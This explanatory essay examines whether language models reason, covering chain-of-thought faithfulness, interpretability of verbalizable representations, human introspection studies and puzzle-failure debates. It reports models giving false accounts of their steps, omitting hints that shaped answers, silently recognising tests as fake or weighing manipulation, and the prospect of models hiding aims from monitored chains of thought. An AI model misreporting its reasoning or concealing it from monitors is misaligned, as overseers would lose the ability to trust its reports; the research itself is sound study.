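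They also give a reason to expect the problem to persist. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and work out the division, but a sentence can follow only one of these routes. This explains why chains of thought leave things out, but not why Claude described a route it never took. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. By its classification, 21.7% of the papers, and 14 of the 35 on medicine, rely on the chains as a true account of a model's computation.

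Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. They hold that a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. They tested three small models and reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of the chains failing the hint test. But when they replaced failed chains with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so those chains had influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

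Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question and measured how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. If n chains switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k chains from n. For a professor's opinion, this reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 50%. It hardly rose at all for hints in the metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness. But if a model mentions the hint in one chain out of ten, the formula gives about 80% for 16 chains, just because there are more of them. A witness who admits to a bribe in one interview out of ten hasn't been candid in the other nine.

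The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain to record every internal operation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. Whether a chain that omits a hint is faithful depends largely on what it contains instead. If a professor's opinion leads the model to choose one of two options, and the chain compares both but omits the opinion, its account may be true but incomplete. When Claude presented 0.8 as a cosine it had worked out, the account was false.

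METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) proposes a different standard. METR, which evaluates AI models, treats the chain as a scratchpad and asks whether an observer can learn from it what the model is doing. The usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR therefore created 131 hints of varying difficulty and added them to mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve. One hint gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of placeholder Latin, which comes to 4,056.

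METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written steps. It found only three in which the model may have both failed to mention the clue and failed to show how it worked the clue out. This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which doing either is enough. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The written steps pass because they contain the calculation, although the model lied about where the numbers came from. Models weren't reliably faithful, even with difficult clues, when METR required them to acknowledge the clue.

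METR also had another model read each chain, without seeing the prompt, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly ruled out 96.2% of those without one, and it did almost as well when the chain was unfaithful. But METR had told the detector what kind of behaviour to look for, and had used an unnatural prompt to make the solvers rely on the clues at all. The result shows that a chain can be good evidence about a model whether or not its statements are true. It also fits the rotation task, where small models had to write down intermediate results to reach the answer.

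Companies that develop reasoning models have reported that a chain of thought may omit or misstate what influenced an answer, but they still find it useful for monitoring.

### What a model could put into words

If a model can report some of its processing but not the rest, its reports might be reliable about some steps and guesswork about others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence of such a division in Anthropic's models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in the current conversation.

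At each layer, the model's state for a given token is a long list of numbers, h. A small change to h affects what the model writes then and later. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then calculated

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W converts the model's final state into a score for each word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranking of the words that the state would, on average, lead the model to write. The averaging picks out what the model could say in general, not just what it is about to say next.

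When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it counted to five. The words "halfway" and "done" also ranked highly in its internal states, although neither appeared in the instruction or the reply. When these representations were suppressed, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic gives the example that once the model has represented "France" in this form, it can use that representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

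These results suggest that the representations a model can report are also the ones it uses for its more deliberate reasoning. If so, there is more reason to trust its report on a difficult chain of inferences than on a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be unable to describe the two paths it used to add 36 and 59, in which case it could only offer a plausible method when asked. But a model may also leave out things it could report. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model had recognised a test as fake, or was considering how to manipulate someone, when its text mentioned neither.

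The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the contents of access consciousness in people, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### How well people report their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned the position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied it could have had any effect. Turpin and colleagues later found something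 very similar with the position of multiple-choice options.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment that resembles the hint test. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and many of them soon found the solution. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped them.

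Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what makes people act, without observing the actual causes. This is why observers who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. Lindsey and colleagues account for Claude's claim that it carried the 1 in much the same way, except that Claude learned the common explanation from text.

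In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed over the chosen picture. In some trials, they used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some named a feature that only this face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

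These experiments leave open whether people can sometimes report their reasoning. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly reliable when they say aloud what they are attending to while solving a problem, and much less so when they explain themselves afterwards. The shoppers and the people with the photographs were explaining themselves afterwards, as was Claude when it described how it did its sum. A chain of thought is more like talking while solving, so there is some reason to expect it to be more reliable. But a person who thinks aloud is describing thoughts she is having anyway, whereas a model's chain can be useful without describing anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related criticism that people read text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies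 this.

A model's false account of its steps doesn't show that it isn't thinking. The shoppers in the human experiments saw, compared and chose, even though they explained their choices falsely. But the comparison doesn't show that a model is thinking either. Poor explanations aren't our reason for believing that the shoppers think, and making the same mistakes doesn't make a model more like a thinker. The model copied its explanations from people, so it would probably share many of their mistakes whether or not it thinks.

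Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. First, we can check what people say in important matters against documents and other evidence. Second, developers can train a model, even unintentionally, to hide its aims from its chain of thought. Third, we may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person. The first reason is weak, because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times with one word changed, which no court can do with a witness. The other two are better, but they concern how far we should rely on a model's account, not whether the model reasons.

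If reports are weak evidence for both people and models, researchers can compare them without asking for explanations. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after up to 15 presses the player had to name the odd one out. The researchers used only the players' choices to estimate, for example, how quickly each player forgot earlier results. They found that activity inside one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, followed the round-by-round changes that these estimates predicted. This evidence is only correlational, because activity can follow a quantity that the model doesn't use, but it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons.

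## Do failures on harder or unfamiliar problems show that a model only imitates reasoning?

If a pupil could do the sums in her textbook but not similar ones, her teacher would suspect that she had memorized the answers. Critics of language models apply the same test. They reword or lengthen a problem that a model can solve, and if the model then fails, they conclude that it was only matching patterns from its training text.

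Melanie Mitchell's *Can Large Language Models Reason?* explains that generality matters because nobody can trust a model with problems unlike any in its training text if it depends on resemblance to that text. Early models gave good reason to worry about this, since some did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in their training text than with rarer ones. Horace He, an undergraduate at Cornell, reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before its training cutoff and none of ten from after it.

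### Small changes to familiar problems

Some researchers alter a problem in a way that shouldn't make it harder for anyone who understands it. Mitchell describes one such experiment, by Wu and colleagues. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so item 1 of "orange, banana, apple" is "banana". Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short programs would print in an imaginary version of Python that numbers from 1, so that item 1 is "orange". A human programmer could presumably adapt at once, but GPT-4 got far fewer right than in ordinary Python. It also did worse at judging whether chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places. But it often still beat chance, and Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in one model.

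In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular test into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, often much higher. Perhaps the training text included the original questions. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

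They also reported a gap of more than 12 percentage points between one model's best and worst results on the 50 sets of questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with an 80% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points through luck alone. The gap from luck would be smaller if the model always solved some of the questions.

Their most striking result came from adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. For example, a problem about 36 red sweets and 59 green ones might include the detail that five of the sweets are smaller than the rest. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead try to replicate steps from their training text. The drop in scores is good evidence for this, because the extra clause leaves the necessary steps unchanged and hardly lengthens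 the problem. But a pupil who has learned that her teacher rarely mentions a number without a purpose might also subtract the five small sweets.

### A world with two operations

Large models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure which problems are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the training text included the intermediate result as a short chain of thought.

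The models got everything right on combinations from the training text. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on every combination except moving the first letter twice, and tested them on that one. The models' written steps were always correct, but their final answers were correct only 0.01% of the time.

By contrast, when models had seen the operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other, all their answers were right but all their steps were wrong. This is possible because the order doesn't affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN whether the intermediate string is NCCYR or PPLEA, so a model that writes the wrong one can still reach the right answer.

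Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training text. They support this with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on a problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It guarantees that a model that did well in training will do well on similar problems, but it doesn't imply that the model will do badly on different ones. If B is 1 and Δ is one half, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the theorem is consistent with any result from a perfect score to complete failure.

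The case for a mirage therefore rests on the experiments, which show that a small model can write correct steps without being able to use them. It is less clear how far this applies to large models. A model trained on text with only two operations, in three combinations, has little opportunity to learn that operations can combine freely. Ordinary text combines the same ideas in many more ways. The small models also learned the new combination quickly when a small share of it, about 0.015%, was added to their training. Zhao and colleagues report that models of up to 14 billion parameters depend on their training data in the same way, but the leading models are much larger.

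### Longer versions of the same puzzle

A group at Apple made problems longer without changing their rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: a stack of n discs has to go from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disc may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
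- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue pieces, in a row with one gap between them, have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: stacks of blocks have to be rearranged by moving only the top ones.

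The researchers gave several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight discs.

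The reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put a procedure for solving the puzzle into the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

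### Output limits, impossible puzzles and strict scoring

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blames the failures on the design of the experiments. Lawsen gives Anthropic's Claude Opus most of the credit for this reply. Some models had stopped partway through Tower of Hanoi with a note that the full list of moves would be too long. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for 12 discs, which takes 4,095 moves, but not for 13. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine discs, and suggests that they stop earlier than they have to.

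That can't be the main explanation, because the models made illegal moves long before the list was complete. With ten discs, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

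Lawsen rightly objected that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. They later dropped these cases, but replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, usually by about the fourth of 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had little trouble with a boat for two, the size they had used for three pairs. It also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

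The scoring demanded that every move be correct. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. For ten discs and an accuracy of 99.9% per move, this gives

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

so a solver who makes one slip in a thousand moves would fail almost two times out of three. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict a sharp collapse, since each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

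The calculation is correct, but it doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues observed. If the first error comes after about 100 moves, the model makes roughly one mistake per hundred moves, not one per thousand. At that rate it would complete only 73% of five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs its first error came before move 50, earlier than with ten. Its error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, although the rules stay the same.

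### Errors that accumulate

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data badly. They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts, is slightly inaccurate. Over a long text the inaccuracies add up, until the model produces a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length c perfectly is

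a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this with independent errors, when both give 63% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

A model whose errors accumulate does almost perfectly on short tasks, but gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. This looks like a collapse of reasoning, even if the model uses the same method throughout.

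Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks. For Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that determines every move. The position of the last 1 in the move's number in binary, counted from the right, shows which disc to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third disc moves. Accuracy still fell with length, much as the formula predicted. They attribute this to small errors accumulating, not to a failure of reasoning.

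Their formula has two adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit less impressive, and it doesn't explain why 12 discs should lead to earlier mistakes than ten. It also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model to use a single digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked.

If the models' main weakness is carrying out long procedures, that would explain why giving them the procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. For Checker Jumping, the procedure they were given was a trial-and-error search, so they still had much of the work to do.

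The shrinking chains are harder to explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same decline when each reply had to contain only a few moves, so long lists can't be the only cause. Training may be part of the reason. Under DeepSeek's training method, a question that all 16 attempts get wrong doesn't show which attempts were better, so training doesn't reward persistence on problems far beyond a model's ability.

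### What newer models can and can't do

Some of the sceptics' expectations have not held up. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal, and doubted that language models could do this. Models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have settled a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is correct, the model can't have retrieved it from its training text, because nobody had written one before.

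In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) regard such results as a sign that models can reason about unfamiliar problems to some extent. But they also found a task on which two leading models collapse.

In their task, the model has to discover a hidden rule one part at a time. Each example is a row of 0s and 1s with a result of 0 or 1. Each part of the rule has a switch and three assigned positions out of 12, and the part is active if its switch is on and all three positions hold a 1. The result is 1 if an odd number of parts are active. The model sees the parts discovered so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next part. It works out what the known parts contribute to each result, removes that, and looks for three positions that explain the remainder. A random guess at the three positions would be right once in 220 times.

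| Known parts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues call this a test of reasoning outside the training distribution, but the principle is just as familiar with 127 known parts as with 15. Only the amount of bookkeeping grows. With 127 parts, about half of them switched on in each example, a solver has to make roughly 2,000 small checks without an error, which few people would manage with pencil and paper.

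In a further experiment, the researchers let two small models see a successful program but no longer let them run it. The models got fewer than one in 200 answers right on the next part. They could write a suitable procedure but couldn't carry it out, which agrees with what Shojaee and colleagues found when they gave models a procedure.

Whether running code should count is disputed. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to using software in an exam on integration by hand, and use the Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. Their point is fair for Tower of Hanoi, because standard programs for it are easy to find. On a less familiar problem, deciding what to compute and writing the program can be most of the reasoning. But a running program takes the steps itself, whereas the clerk's paper only stores his results. Anyone applying the step criterion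 here therefore has to apply it to the model and the program together.

AI agents also struggle with research that has no set procedure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have undervalued approaches they hadn't taken in their own work. Still, the agents had to decide which experiments were worth doing, and a puzzle with fixed rules doesn't test that.

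### What a failure or a success can show

A pupil who understands addition will probably go wrong in a sum with a thousand digits, so someone can be able to reason about a kind of problem without being able to solve every problem of that kind. The argument from failure assumes that this is impossible. Mitchell acknowledges that people reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones. But she adds that people can sometimes reason without relying on familiar content, given time and a reason to try, and that when she wrote, nobody had systematically shown that language models can do this.

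A failure is weaker evidence against reasoning the more likely a reasoner would be to fail in the same way. Suppose a mere imitator would fail at ten-disc Tower of Hanoi nine times out of ten. A solver who understood the puzzle but made an average of one mistake per thousand moves would fail 64% of the time. The imitator is only about 1.4 times as likely to fail, so a failure is weak evidence of imitation. Renumbering a list or adding an irrelevant clause is a better test, because it adds little work for someone who understands the problem. The best evidence that models only imitate reasoning therefore comes from tests of this kind, though much of it comes from models that are now several years old.

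A failure also can't show that a model never reasons. GPT-4 may have adapted some of its knowledge of Python to the new numbering and relied on habit for the rest, much like a pupil who half understands carrying in arithmetic.

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it either. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen concluded that their reasoning was intact. But that program is a standard exercise, so a model could have memorised it. New problems make memorised answers less likely, but solving them still doesn't show what method the model used. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, and researchers had to look inside the model to discover that it hadn't carried the 1.

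### Programs as participants in experiments

Psychologists who study human reasoning don't expect their participants to be right every time, and they learn a good deal from the mistakes. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, propose to treat programs the same way. They think that chatbots pass Turing's test without thinking, and they want to ask a narrower question, whether a program reasons as people do. Their procedure is as follows:

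1. Give the program experiments in which people's inferences differ from standard logic. From "It is cold or cloudy", for example, people infer that it is possibly cold, although this doesn't follow in the standard logics of possibility.
2. If the program answers as people do, ask it to explain. People deny that "Ann is intelligent" implies "Ann is intelligent or she is rich, or both", although the inference is logically valid. A humanlike explanation would be that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.
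3. If it passes that too, examine its source code for the main components of programs that are known to simulate human reasoning, such as one system for quick intuitions and another for deliberation.

Johnson-Laird and Ragni's procedure has an advantage over scores on difficult puzzles because it takes into account which mistakes a system makes as well as how many. It also examines the process that produces the answers, which Turing's rules did not allow. But a language model could learn the typical human answers from its training text, perhaps even from psychologists' papers. The procedure's second step relies on the program's account of its own reasoning, which may be wrong, as people's accounts of their own reasons often are.

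The third step is the most informative, but it is hard to apply to a language model because the source code shows how the network is built and almost nothing about how it reaches a particular conclusion. Johnson-Laird and Ragni accept that the result would be inconclusive for a program based on deep learning until some other method can explain how it reasons. Experiments like those on Claude's addition are a start toward such a method.

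A program that failed their test might still reason. A logician who accepts the inference about Ann disagrees with most people but is correct, and a machine that had worked out the inference would be correct too. Block's Martians, whose psychological mechanisms are quite unlike ours, might fail all three steps and still be intelligent.
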